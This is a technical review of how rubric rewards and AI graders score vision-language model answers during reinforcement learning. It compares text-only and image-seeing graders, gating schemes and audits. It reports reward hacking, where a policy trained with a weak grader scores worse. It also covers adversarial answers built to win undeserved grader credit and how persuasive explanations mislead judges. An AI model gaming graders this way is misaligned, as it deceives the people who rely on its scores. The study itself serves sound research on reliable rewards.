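The reward has the same limitation because it is a list of equally weighted presence criteria, and the instructions tell the grader to base its judgment on whether each fact is present, "not on its correctness or relevance". A response to the bar chart question could state that Q2 is 19, then reason as if it were 14, and still receive credit for the first statement.

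Perception-R1 also needed a capable grader. When smaller models from the same family did the grading, the visual reward rose quickly and levelled off early, while the policy's accuracy suffered. With a 7-billion-parameter grader, the trained policy scored lower than the untrained one on two mathematics benchmarks, at 46.1% against 47.4% and 24.2% against 25.1%. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as severe reward hacking. The result limits the cost argument, at least for general-purpose models not trained as graders. With the larger model, grading took 47.5 of the 154.3 seconds in an average training step.

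Perception-R1 also tested a grader that sees the image, a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model that rated from 0 to 1 how well each response matched the image. Its ratings levelled off after about 100 steps, and from then on the policy's final answers were less accurate than with the paper's main method. The policy's average accuracy over the eight benchmarks was 51.0%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the image, because the image-seeing grader also had no list of facts and gave only one overall rating.

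The researchers also reversed a random share of the text-only grader's verdicts. The average fell from 53.0% to 51.9% with 10% reversed and to 51.5% with 20%. They describe the method as robust because both averages are above the 50.6% from final-answer training. However, 51.5% is slightly below the average with the repetition penalty and no visual reward, so at that error rate the visual facts no longer seem to help. Random errors are also easier to tolerate than consistent ones, because a policy cannot learn to exploit them.

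### RLR³: extracting values before checking them

In Perception-R1, one model both finds the relevant statement in a response and decides whether it matches the stored fact. Yu and colleagues' method, RLR³, separates these tasks wherever it can. Several leading models see the image and reference answer for each question and propose criteria. A further step merges the proposals, keeps the criteria that most of them share, and checks the stored values. Each criterion has a description, a weight from 1 to 3, and a label of essential or additional. The correct value is stored separately and must not appear in the description.

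What happens next depends on the kind of criterion.

If a program can check the value, the grader only extracts it. For the criterion "states the value for Q2", the grader receives the question, the response, the description and the type of check, but not the chart or the stored value of 19. If it returns "20", a fixed program compares this with 19 and gives no credit. If the response never states a value, the grader should return an empty string, which also gets no credit. The programs can compare text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, and the positions of points or boxes in an image. About 61% of the criteria in the grader's data use one of these programs.

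Other criteria need a judgment about meaning, such as whether the response explains that the tallest bar need not be the one that rose most. For these, the grader does receive a written reference, but still not the image, and awards 0, 0.5 or 1. (The published grading prompt still mentions an associated image, although the description of the method is clear that neither route provides one.)

In ordinary rubric grading, a lenient grader can accept "about 20" for 19. The first route prevents this with a fixed comparison, but it works only if the grader extracts a value. Yu and colleagues therefore do not let the rubric writer reduce a complex judgment to a yes-or-no value. For example, if the criterion were "the response correctly places the man to the left of the bicycle" and the stored value were "true", the check would look fixed, but the grader would still decide whether the placement was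 correct.

A general-purpose model did not follow this procedure reliably, judging 71.7% of criteria correctly before training. Yu and colleagues trained it on 18,251 examples, treating the combined verdicts of several leading models as correct, and its accuracy rose to 95.0%. The trained model judged every criterion correctly in 87.3% of responses. These figures measure agreement with other models' verdicts on the same written rubric, not whether the rubric describes the image correctly.

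### The essential-first gate

RLR³ gates the reward, setting it to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more essential criteria receive only partial credit. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum of all the scores. The gate is meant to stop a response from making up for a serious failure with minor successes. Responses that repeat themselves in a loop, mix languages or exceed the length limit also receive zero reward.

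Before applying the gate, the method stretches the scores on each criterion within the group of responses. Two transcriptions of a label can both score above 0.9 for similarity when one contains a single mistake and the other ten, and stretching widens the gap between them. Limits on the stretching prevent full marks in a group where every response fails. Because the gate uses the stretched scores, a response that scores 0.97 on two essential criteria receives nothing if another response in the group scores 0.99 on both.

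How the gate affects visual accuracy depends on which criteria are essential. The instructions for rubric writers define essential criteria as the core information the question asks for. Relevant image facts and intermediate steps are additional, and a rubric may omit them. In the bar chart rubric, that would make "Q2 rose most" essential and the three bar values additional. The table applies this gate to the four answers from the first section, with the same weights and with scores shown as a share of the maximum.

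| Answer | Score without gate | Advantage | Score with gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads Q1, Q2 and Q4 correctly, concludes Q2 | 1.0 | +1.63 | 1.0 | +1.59 |
| Reads the same bars correctly, concludes Q4 | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0 | −0.86 |
| Gives 10, 20 and 22 for those bars, concludes Q2 | 0.4 | −0.82 | 0.4 | +0.12 |
| Misreads only Q2, as 14, and concludes Q4 | 0.4 | −0.82 | 0 | −0.86 |

Without the gate, training discourages the third answer, which misreads all three bars. Adding the gate makes that answer more likely, because both answers with the wrong conclusion drop to zero, which leaves it slightly above the group's average. This brings back part of the problem with final-answer rewards. A gate protects visual accuracy only for the visual facts it requires. If the rubric writer had also marked the bar values as essential, only the first answer would have earned any reward.

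### Results against final-answer rewards

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open vision-language model with 30 billion parameters, on three collections of questions. For each collection, they compared RLR³ with a final-answer reward on 15 benchmarks covering mathematics, general image questions, counting, documents and charts. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5%.

| Training collection | Final-answer reward | RLR³ | Difference |
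|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4% | 77.7% | +1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4% | 78.1% | +1.7 |
| DeepVision | 77.4% | 78.2% | +0.8 |

RLR³ did better in 31 of the 45 individual comparisons, worse in 12 and equally well in 2. In the paper's results, the gain on OpenMMR is the largest of the three, although the paper's discussion describes it as smaller than the other two and suggests that visual puzzles limited it.

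The counting benchmark is probably the closest of the 15 to a test of perception alone. The untrained model scored 88.7% on it. Final-answer training made little difference, with the three policies scoring 87.3%, 89.7% and 88.3%. After RLR³ they scored 93.2%, 90.3% and 92.6%. This suggests that the rubric reward improved how the policies read images, at least for counting questions.

For this comparison, the researchers saved each policy every 100 steps over 1,000 steps and reported the version with the best average on the same 15 benchmarks. This selection favours both methods, and the differences between them are small enough for it to matter. The comparison also changes the criteria, value extraction, score stretching and gate together, so it cannot show that withholding the image helped. When RubiCap changed only the grader, replacing a text-only model with a larger one that sees the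 image, the policy's win rate hardly changed.

### An audit with 1,000 bad answers

Yu and colleagues provide more specific evidence for withholding the image by testing the grader itself. They took 1,000 ordinary responses and constructed another 1,000 with known faults, 250 of each of four kinds. Some discussed the problem but gave no final answer, and some were fluent but irrelevant. Wrong-but-plausible responses were reasonable in form but got at least one important element wrong. Adversarial responses used tricks that had won undeserved credit in an earlier search.

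A language model wrote the first three kinds by altering real responses, and recorded the credit each one deserved. Two other models checked these records, and the researchers discarded any response that did not match its record.

One question in the audit was which component in a diagram of a power station uses coal and water to make steam. The response described "the main heat exchange vessel" at length but never named the boiler. The extractor returned an empty string, so the response received no credit, while a grader that judged the response directly gave it full credit. In an adversarial example, the question was about the cheapest book in a price list. The response buried the prices in irrelevant calculus and never named the book, and again only the direct grader gave it credit.

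The table shows how often the grader was right on ordinary responses and how often it gave undeserved credit to the faulty ones.

| Setting | Ordinary: accuracy | No final answer: false acceptance | Irrelevant: false acceptance | Wrong but plausible: false acceptance | Adversarial: false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Grader also sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
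| Everything exposed, including stored values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No fixed checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The settings perform almost equally on ordinary responses, so a developer who tested only those would see no reason to prefer one. On faulty responses, the default does best in every column. However, for plausible but wrong responses, showing the grader the image adds only one percentage point, which could be chance.

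The size of the sampling error depends on what the percentages count. They cannot be shares of the 250 responses, because 6.6% of 250 is 16.5. The 95.0% accuracy on ordinary responses also equals the grader's accuracy per criterion, not the 87.3% it achieved per response. The rates are therefore per criterion. At an average of 3.15 criteria per response, each category has about 788 criteria, or fewer if the rates include only criteria that deserved no credit. If the two settings had graded separate sets of responses, the standard error of the difference would be

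√(0.056 × 0.944 / 788 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 788) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points. The 95% interval around the one-point difference would then run from about −1.4 to +3.4 points, which includes zero.

Both settings graded the same responses, which makes the comparison more precise. A one-point difference is a net change of about 8 criteria. It would be statistically significant if the image caused 10 new false acceptances and removed 2 (p = 0.04), but not if it caused 11 and removed 3 (p = 0.06). The published totals do not show which case is closer to the truth. Criteria for the same response also tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is greater than these calculations suggest.

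The one-point difference is therefore weak evidence that seeing the image makes a grader more likely to accept plausible errors. The overall pattern is somewhat stronger evidence, because false acceptance rose in all four categories when the grader saw the image. The largest rise, 2.6 points, was for responses without a final answer, where a grader would be expected to supply the missing answer itself. When everything was exposed, false acceptance of adversarial responses rose from 18.0% to 22.4%, which is about 2.2 standard errors even if the two sets are treated as separate. The evidence for hiding the stored values is thus better than the evidence for hiding the image.

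Even the default setting gave undeserved credit on 18.0% of the criteria for adversarial responses. The rate was 21.4% for criteria with a fixed check and 13.7% for those that needed a judgment. The two groups contain different criteria, and removing the fixed checks raised the overall rate, so the gap does not mean that fixed checks make matters worse. It does show that a fixed comparison cannot help if the grader has already extracted a value that the response never stated. A grader may be able to infer that value from the question and the rest of the response without seeing the image.

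### Unlisted claims and false references

All the faults in this audit concern information that the rubric asks for. The fixed program or the text-only grader already has the correct values for those facts, so the image adds little and could lead a grader to answer the question instead of grading the response. None of the four categories consists of correct responses with an invented detail added, which is where access to the image could help most. The audit therefore provides little evidence about unlisted claims.

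Text-only grading often ignores ungrounded visual claims by design. Guo and colleagues tell their grader that extra incorrect detail "only matters if it contradicts a criterion". This rule is reasonable for a benchmark that measures whether a model reached the right conclusion, but in a training reward it would let the policy invent details without penalty as long as they didn't contradict a criterion.

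Guo and colleagues also ran their strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, without the images and videos, and instructed it to say when it lacked information and not to guess. It still passed 6.6% of the time, compared with 53.6% when it had the images and videos. Most of these passes seem to be lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, since only 4 of the 522 questions were passed on all three attempts. For one question, the model had to identify what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing and cite visible evidence. It answered that the cause was a flood or debris flow, and cited exposed roots, uprooted trees and broken logs. It had no visual input, but its answer happened to match the reference and the grader accepted it. A policy trained with such a grader could learn to state typical evidence for a scene whether or not that evidence is visible.

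Self-contained criteria can also fail to check whether an output is faithful to the original image. In a separate test, Patel and colleagues compared their grader's verdicts with those of people who judged the outputs without seeing the criteria. The two agreed on 70.8% of outputs overall and on 66.5% of images. The researchers then examined a small sample of outputs that the grader had accepted and people had rejected. Most were edits of an image or video that did not stay true to the original. The grader had the original file, but it probably accepted these edits because the criteria described what the new image should contain without requiring the rest to remain unchanged.

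A text-only grader can detect some inventions if the training data is arranged to expose them. *SemReward-VL* (2026) trains a model to describe videos for assessments of child development, and a text-only model, Qwen3-8B, grades the descriptions. Part of the reward depends on whether a description has sufficient evidence and implies the same result as a clinician's recorded assessment. Some training examples are mismatched pairs, for which the correct response is to abstain. If the model describes the expected behaviour anyway, the grader can mark the description as unfounded without seeing the video, and the model loses credit. This discourages invention when the relevant evidence is missing altogether, but it cannot catch a false detail in a description of the right video.

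The remaining weakness is that the written facts can be wrong or incomplete. When Xiao and colleagues checked the visual facts for 100 of their problems, they found minor errors in 4. That rate is low, but with a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. At 4%, about 58 of the 1,442 training problems would contain a false fact. Training went through the whole collection 25 times, so each of those errors would have come up repeatedly. Guo and colleagues had at least three reviewers approve every question and its criteria, and kept only 522 of the 3,466 questions that people wrote. Discarding that large a share would be impractical for most training sets. Yu and colleagues, who use models to write their criteria, acknowledge that rubric quality can become a bottleneck, especially when the rubric writer does not specify enough of the visual evidence.

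A false fact in the rubric does more damage when grading is strict. For example, a criterion may state that "Q1 is 10" when the bar in the chart is at 12. Under a weighted sum, an accurate answer loses one point out of five. If the criterion is essential, the gate removes the entire reward from every answer that reads the bar correctly. Neither the extractor nor the program can detect the mistake, but a grader that could see the chart might.

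## Graders that see the image

A grader that can see the bar chart has the information to notice that Q1 is 12, not 10, or that the target line described in an answer isn't in the chart. To use that information, it has to read the chart correctly and rely on that reading when it grades. Experiments show that graders often fail to do both.

### Two ways to credit a false description

*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies graders that fail to mark down answers whose visual claims contradict the image. It calls this perceptual judgment bias and separates two causes. The grader may misread the image, so that a false description seems right, or it may read the image correctly when asked about it directly but still credit the false description. Suppose a bar chart shows 19 for Q2 and an answer says 14. A grader that also reads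 the bar as 14 has misread the image, and better vision would help it. A grader that replies "19" when asked for the value of Q2 but still gives the answer full credit has not used its correct reading, so better vision would not help.

To measure the two failures, the researchers pair a correct answer with a minimally edited copy that changes a visual detail, such as a color, count or position, but keeps the reasoning plausible. An edited answer about the chart might give Q2 as 14 and conclude that Q4 rose most, which would follow if Q2 were 14. The grader sees the image and scores each answer as a whole, without separate criteria. It makes an error if it scores the edited copy at least as high as the original. The researchers also ask the grader the original question about the image. If it answers wrongly, they attribute the scoring error to misreading the image, and if it answers correctly,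 they conclude that it failed to apply what it saw.

| Grader | Misread the image | Read the image correctly but credited the false description | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general-purpose model, while Flex-Judge was trained specifically as a grader, using only text. For both, more than half of the errors came from ignoring a correct reading of the image. The total number of errors is more certain than the share with this cause, because a grader can guess the right answer to the direct question, or get it wrong for a reason unrelated to the edited detail.

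Both graders preferred the correct answer more than 80% of the time when the edited copy also contained a logical mistake, but their accuracy fell by over 10% when only the visual detail was wrong. A grader can therefore do well on a benchmark that mixes both kinds of error by spotting bad reasoning, without checking the image closely.

### How newer graders perform

These two graders are small. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 graders, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each received an image, a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The answer appeared either alone or with a short justification or step-by-step reasoning written by GPT-5.4 mini. Because the image and the answer stayed the same, the experiment isolates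 the effect of the explanation. In the main experiments, graders gave one verdict on the whole answer rather than judging separate criteria.

The main test had 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. The table shows how often selected graders rejected them.

| Grader | Wrong answers, alone | Wrong answers, with justification | Wrong answers, with reasoning | Correct answers, alone | Correct answers, with justification |
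|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 63.5% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 27.1% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 34.4% | 22.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8% | 26.0% | 18.8% | 27.4% | 9.5% |
| Average of all 14 | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 23.3% | 12.6% |

On average, graders rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plain justification. Arguments written with persuasion techniques had about the same effect, a drop of 12.5 points. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna did not become more lenient toward wrong answers, but neither was reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro still accepted about a third of the wrong answers, and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected wrong answers only slightly more often than correct ones when it judged them without justifications.

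These rates come from a hard test. When the graders answered the questions themselves, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 65.0% right and GPT-5.4 got 58.9%, so much of the problem may be that they could not read the images well enough. The individual rows are also less certain than the average, since the drop for GPT-5.4 is a net change of only 8 answers out of 96.

Explanations made the graders reject fewer correct answers too. To tell whether they had become more lenient or worse at telling right from wrong, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. If H is the share of wrong answers a grader rejects and F is the share of correct answers it rejects, then

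d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = ½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that the grader separates right from wrong better, and a lower c means that it accepts answers more readily. For example, a grader that goes from rejecting 50% of wrong answers and 16% of correct ones to rejecting 31% and 7% has a d′ of about 1.0 both times, but c falls by about 0.5. The real graders changed in a similar way. With explanations, their average c fell by between 0.39 and 0.45, while d′ showed no clear change.

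GRPO compares answers within a group, so equal leniency toward all of them would largely cancel out, but leniency toward answers with convincing explanations would raise those answers above the rest. Explanations also raised the ratings of wrong answers more in the format closest to real training, where the answer and explanation form a single response. The increase was 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 when the two were separate.

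In a further test, the graders correctly answered an average of 93.2% of 70 easy questions. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to these questions when the answers stood alone, but 77% when persuasive arguments accompanied them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, yet its rejection rate fell by 6.2 points when the arguments were added. Newer models therefore also show the failure that Park and colleagues found in small ones, where a grader credits a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly.

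### What graders learn from text alone

One reason a grader may neglect the image is that its training never required it to use the image. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which learn from pairs of better and worse answers to give each answer a single score. They trained three reward models, each on a different dataset, starting from the vision-language model InternVL2-8B. The table shows how often each model preferred the better answer in new pairs from its own training dataset.

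| Images available | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training and testing | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| In training only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Never | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

The models hardly needed the images, because they could usually tell from the text which answer was better. In POVID, for example, the worse answers are good answers with hallucinations added, and these additions often describe things the question did not ask about. A model can learn to penalise such descriptions without checking whether they are true.

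Shortcuts like this fail on other data. When Li and colleagues tested each model on the two datasets it had not trained on, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. In one case accuracy was 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing. The models' accuracy also averaged 39.5 points lower on pairs that a text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right.

Their remedy is to train a text-only copy alongside the main model and give more weight to the pairs on which the copy does badly. The weight of each pair is

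weight = L_text / (L_image + L_text)

where L_text and L_image measure how badly the text-only copy and the main model do on the pair. If the main model's loss is 0.3, the weight is 0.25 when the copy's loss is 0.1 and 0.75 when it is 0.9. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, at a cost of 1.2 points on familiar ones.

General-purpose models show a similar weakness when developers simply prompt them to grade. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o chose the answer people preferred 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 66.9% and 64.9%. Both models tended to choose the more informative answer, meaning the one with more explanation, facts or context. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.0 percentage points lower when the more informative answer was the worse one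 than when it was the better one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 40.6 points lower. Differences in answer length explained only part of this gap.

In one example, a question asked for the name of a park. One answer correctly left the name out because the image didn't show it, while the other gave an invented name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. The grader preferred the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the name was not visible.

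The grading instructions may have contributed to this, since they called for helpfulness, depth and detail as well as accuracy. A grader that checks a single visual criterion has no such instruction, so it may be less biased toward informative answers. Neither study tested this, because both compared whole answers.

### Training a grader to penalize visual errors

Park and colleagues try to correct the bias with training examples in which the visual error is known. They create these in four steps.

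1. They take a preferred answer from an existing dataset and keep it only if it matches the known solution.
2. A strong vision-language model, such as GPT-5, lists visual details that matter to the question but do not appear in its text.
3. A model writes two wrong versions of the answer. One changes visual details and keeps the logical structure, and the other also introduces a logical mistake.
4. An automatic check discards versions that still reach the correct final answer.

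The grader in training, Perception-Judge, sees the image and scores all three answers. The correct order is the accurate answer first, the visually wrong one second, and the visually and logically wrong one last. The reward is 1 for this order, 2/3 if one neighboring pair is swapped, 1/3 if the order is further off, and 0 if it is fully reversed or the output is in the wrong format. Training uses GRPO for one pass through about 3,000 examples.

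This training cut Flex-Judge's error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%. Errors from misreading the image fell from 9.4% to 6.7%, and errors from ignoring a correct reading fell from 14.1% to 7.6%. The larger improvement in the second category is plausible, since ranking answers can teach a grader to use what it sees more directly than it can teach it to see better.

However, the test uses the same kind of edited answers as the training, so Perception-Judge may have learned to recognize signs of editing in the text, much as the POVID model learned to recognize added descriptions. Repeating the test without the image would help settle this, because a grader that still preferred the accurate answer would have to be using the text.

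Agreement with human ratings also improved less than the error rate did. The correlation between the grader's scores and human scores rose from 0.404 to 0.466. In a separate comparison with 10,000 training examples per version, ordinary preference pairs raised it to 0.454. Pairs that included the edited answers raised it to 0.458, and ranking the accurate answer together with its two edited versions raised it to 0.476. Most of the gain in agreement therefore did not depend on isolating visual errors, although the edited answers may have mattered more for the test of visual errors.

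The discarding step leaves another gap because every wrong version that remains in the training data reaches a wrong conclusion. Perception-Judge is therefore never trained on an answer that correctly names Q2 but invents a target line. In rubric training, a grader that sees the image would need to catch this kind of unlisted claim.

### Looking before scoring

Another approach makes the grader record what it sees before it gives a score. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) train a grader to compare two responses in five stages. The grader describes the images, lists the claims in each response, marks whether each claim is consistent with the description, compares the responses on several general criteria, and scores each response from 1 to 10. The researchers put the description first because models attend less to an image as they write more text. For the bar chart, the grader might write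 that Q2 is 19, list a response's claim that Q2 is 14, and mark the claim as inconsistent.

MJ1 was evaluated on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which contains 4,000 pairs of responses with known preferences, split equally among four tasks. The multimodal reasoning task is the closest to answering questions about images. The others concern generated images, edited images, and conversations that mix text and images. Although MJ1 considers separate criteria, the benchmark tests only its overall preference between the two responses.

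Without training, the five stages raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B slightly, from 53.4% to 55.1% on 500 reasoning pairs and from 62.4% to 66.2% on 500 image-editing pairs. If the two prompts had been tested on separate samples, the standard error of each difference would be about 3 points, so both gains could be noise. The prompts were tested on the same pairs, which makes the comparison more precise, but the published totals aren't enough to calculate how much more.

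Training changed the results far more. The model first imitated worked examples and then trained with GRPO. It received a reward of up to 0.2 for using the required format, 1 for choosing the better response, and another 1 if it preferred the same response after the two swapped places. The researchers added the swap because the model had been choosing the first response about twice as often as the second.

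| Grader | Multimodal reasoning | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, untrained | 57.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| MJ1 | 76.4% | 77.0% |

MJ1 scored 19.1 points higher on reasoning than the untrained model, but lower than Gemini 3 Pro. Its average score was 0.7 points above Gemini 3 Pro's, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. These results show that training can greatly improve a grader, but the effect of the written observations is unclear because the comparison changes the examples, the rewards and the five stages together.

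Writing observations first also has two weaknesses. If MJ1 misreads Q2 as 14, the false claim will pass its check. And because MJ1 receives both responses at the start, a false claim can influence the description meant to expose it.

A question-answering experiment suggests how much this influence can matter. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) paired 499 unusual images with false sentences describing what people would normally expect to see. When GPT-5.1 received the image and the sentence together, it answered 7.9% of the questions correctly. When it first described the image with the sentence in view and then answered in a second step, it scored 63.7%. Hiding the sentence until the second step raised this to 84.2%.

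Hiding the sentence also raised the scores of four of the other five models by 3.5 to 8.2 points, but it lowered Kimi-K2.5's by 5.2 points. The first result also depended heavily on which model wrote the false sentences. Gemini wrote the original ones. When GPT-4o wrote them instead, for a subset of 100 images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with image and sentence together. The experiment still gives a reason to let a grader describe the image before it sees the policy's answer. But the grader doesn't yet know which details the answer will mention, so it might record the bar values but not whether the chart has a footnote.

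Zou and colleagues instead use a grader that first corrects the candidate answers against the image, removing unsupported claims, and then compares the originals with the corrected version. This keeps the check focused on details the answers mention. The method reduced the preference for informative answers by up to 17% and improved accuracy by up to 9.8%.

Simple instructions can help too, but less predictably. Cai and colleagues found that telling ten graders to judge conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers that came with persuasive explanations by 25%, while telling them to answer the question themselves first increased it by 13%. The conservative instruction added 22.7 points for one model and subtracted 1.0 for another, so developers would need to test it on their own grader.

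Marking the object that an answer names can make graders more likely to accept a wrong answer. In a separate test on locating objects, graders rejected 73.0% of wrong answers given alone and 57.5% of those given with a justification. When a red box also marked the object that the answer named, the rate fell to 50.3%. The box correctly showed where that object was, but the object was not the right answer.

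### Ranking answers and scoring them

Most of these tests have the grader pick the better of two answers. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* that this is easier than giving an answer the right score. They had three graders, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, give each of 5,717 answers to image tasks one overall rating from 1 to 5. The graders matched the human rating 32% to 34% of the time and were off by two or more points 24% to 30% of the time.

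The researchers used conformal prediction to measure how informative a single rating is. This method uses half of the data to estimate how large a grader's errors tend to be, then gives each new rating a range meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time. For one of the graders, LLaVA-Critic-7B, the range averaged 3.05 points wide on a scale whose ends are 4 points apart. Its ratings correlated best with human ratings on chart questions (0.51), but the range there was still 3.08 points wide. The grader could tell better chart answers from worse ones to some extent, but a single rating was a poor guide to how good an answer was.

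All three graders overrated bad answers, giving average ratings between 1.9 and 3.0 to those that people rated 1. Some of this is unavoidable, since 1 is the lowest rating and any error on such an answer must raise it. Each human rating also came from only one person, so the human ratings contain errors too. On a set of image captions rated by several people, the range for LLaVA-Critic-7B shrank to 0.68 points. The wide ranges therefore come partly from difficult tasks and unreliable labels.

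For GRPO, the order of the answers matters more than their exact scores. If a grader gives three answers 2, 3 and 4 when they deserve 1, 3 and 5, their advantages do not change. But the order must be right among answers to the same question, and these correlations were calculated across different questions, so the pairwise tests are more relevant.

A yes-or-no criterion makes absolute accuracy important again. Suppose the criterion is "reads Q2 correctly". A grader may rank an answer that gives 19 above one that gives 20, yet accept both as correct. Both answers then get the same credit, so the grader's ranking has no effect on training.

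### Written criteria and individual verdicts

Specific criteria can still make a grader that sees the image more reliable, because they specify what to check. *WebVR* (Dai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task in which models watch a video of a web page and write code to recreate it. Each page has 32 to 248 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an element is present or correctly aligned. Five design experts compared recreated pages for 50 tasks, and three graders judged the same pages with and without the criteria.

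| What the grader received | Agreement with experts, no criteria | Agreement with experts, with criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 59.3% | 76.7% |
| Video of the recreated page | 66.7% | 79.3% |
| Code and video | 64.0% | 86.7% |

These are averages over the three graders. The best single result was 96%, for Kimi-K2.5 with criteria, code and video. With only 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 86% to 99%, and the best of nine results will look better than a typical one. The gain from the criteria is more convincing because it appears for every grader and every type of input.

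The criteria may have helped by supplying missing information as well as by directing the graders' attention. Dai and colleagues describe the graders' input as the code and video of the recreated page. If the graders did not also see the original video, the criteria were their only account of what the page should look like. Part of the gain would then come from the rubric supplying facts that the graders could not otherwise know, as in text-only grading.

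This study had graders judge each criterion separately but compared them with experts only on overall preference. A grader can choose the right page while making many mistakes on individual criteria, if the mistakes affect both pages about equally. When a rubric is used as a training reward, each of those mistakes changes what the policy learns.

A more direct test compares every verdict with a human label, as *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) does for agentic tasks such as coding. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of how often the grader accepts criteria that the response meets and how often it rejects those the response doesn't meet. If responses meet 90% of all criteria, a grader that accepts everything has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. For visual rubrics, this measure would reveal a grader that approves every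 plausible claim. In the audit of RLR³, which also worked criterion by criterion, showing the grader the image slightly increased false acceptance.

The image matters more for a broad criterion such as "makes no claim about the chart that the chart does not support". Even a fairly accurate grader may struggle with this, because it has to find and check every visual claim in the answer. If it wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, and makes these errors independently, it would fail an accurate answer with 20 claims about 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰), but one with three claims only about 6% of the time. A stricter grader would catch more invented claims but would also fail more long, accurate answers.

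## How separate verdicts become one reward

The formula that combines the grader's verdicts determines how much a false visual claim costs, even when every verdict is correct.

### The price of one misread bar

In the bar chart rubric, the three bar values have weight 1 each and "Q2 rose most" has weight 2. Suppose an answer gives Q2 as 17 instead of 19 but meets the other criteria. A weighted sum scores it 4/5, while a gate on the Q2 value scores it 0. The weighted sum is too high here because the false figure doesn't support the conclusion. If Q2 were 17, it would have risen by 5, less than Q4's rise of 6.

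The table shows this answer in a group of four. The last two columns add one grading error, in which the grader rejects the first answer's correct reading of Q2.

| Answer | Sum: score | Sum: advantage | Gate: score | Gate: advantage | Sum with error: advantage | Gate with error: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 1.0 | +1.18 | 1.0 | +1.41 | +0.82 | −0.58 |
| Gives Q2 as 17, otherwise correct | 0.8 | +0.51 | 0 | −0.94 | +0.82 | −0.58 |
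| Reads the bars correctly, concludes Q4 | 0.6 | −0.17 | 0.6 | +0.47 | 0.00 | +1.73 |
| Reads only Q1 correctly, concludes Q4 | 0.2 | −1.52 | 0 | −0.94 | −1.63 | −0.58 |

When the grader makes no mistakes, the sum makes the answer with the false reading more likely and the gate makes it less likely. The gate also starts to reinforce the answer that reads the bars correctly but draws the wrong conclusion, because two of its three competitors score zero. A second gate on the conclusion would prevent this.

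The grading error does much more damage under the gate. With the sum, the fully correct answer drops to 4/5 and still has a positive advantage. With the gate, it gets zero reward, so training discourages it, and the only answer with any reward is one that reaches the wrong conclusion. This risk grows with the number of criteria in the gate. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent, a gate on one criterion gives zero reward to 5% of fully correct answers, and a gate on four does so to 19%. A weighted sum lowers the scores of fully correct answers by 5% on average, regardless of the number of criteria.

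The weights don't fully determine how much an error lowers the reward either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equally weighted criteria can contribute unequally when the grader can give partial credit, because the gap between its scores for meeting and missing a criterion varies. If a grader gives 0.9 for the correct value of Q2 and 0.6 for a wrong one, the misreading lowers the total reward by 0.06 instead of the full 0.2, even though the grader ranked the two readings correctly.

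### Sums and gates in text training

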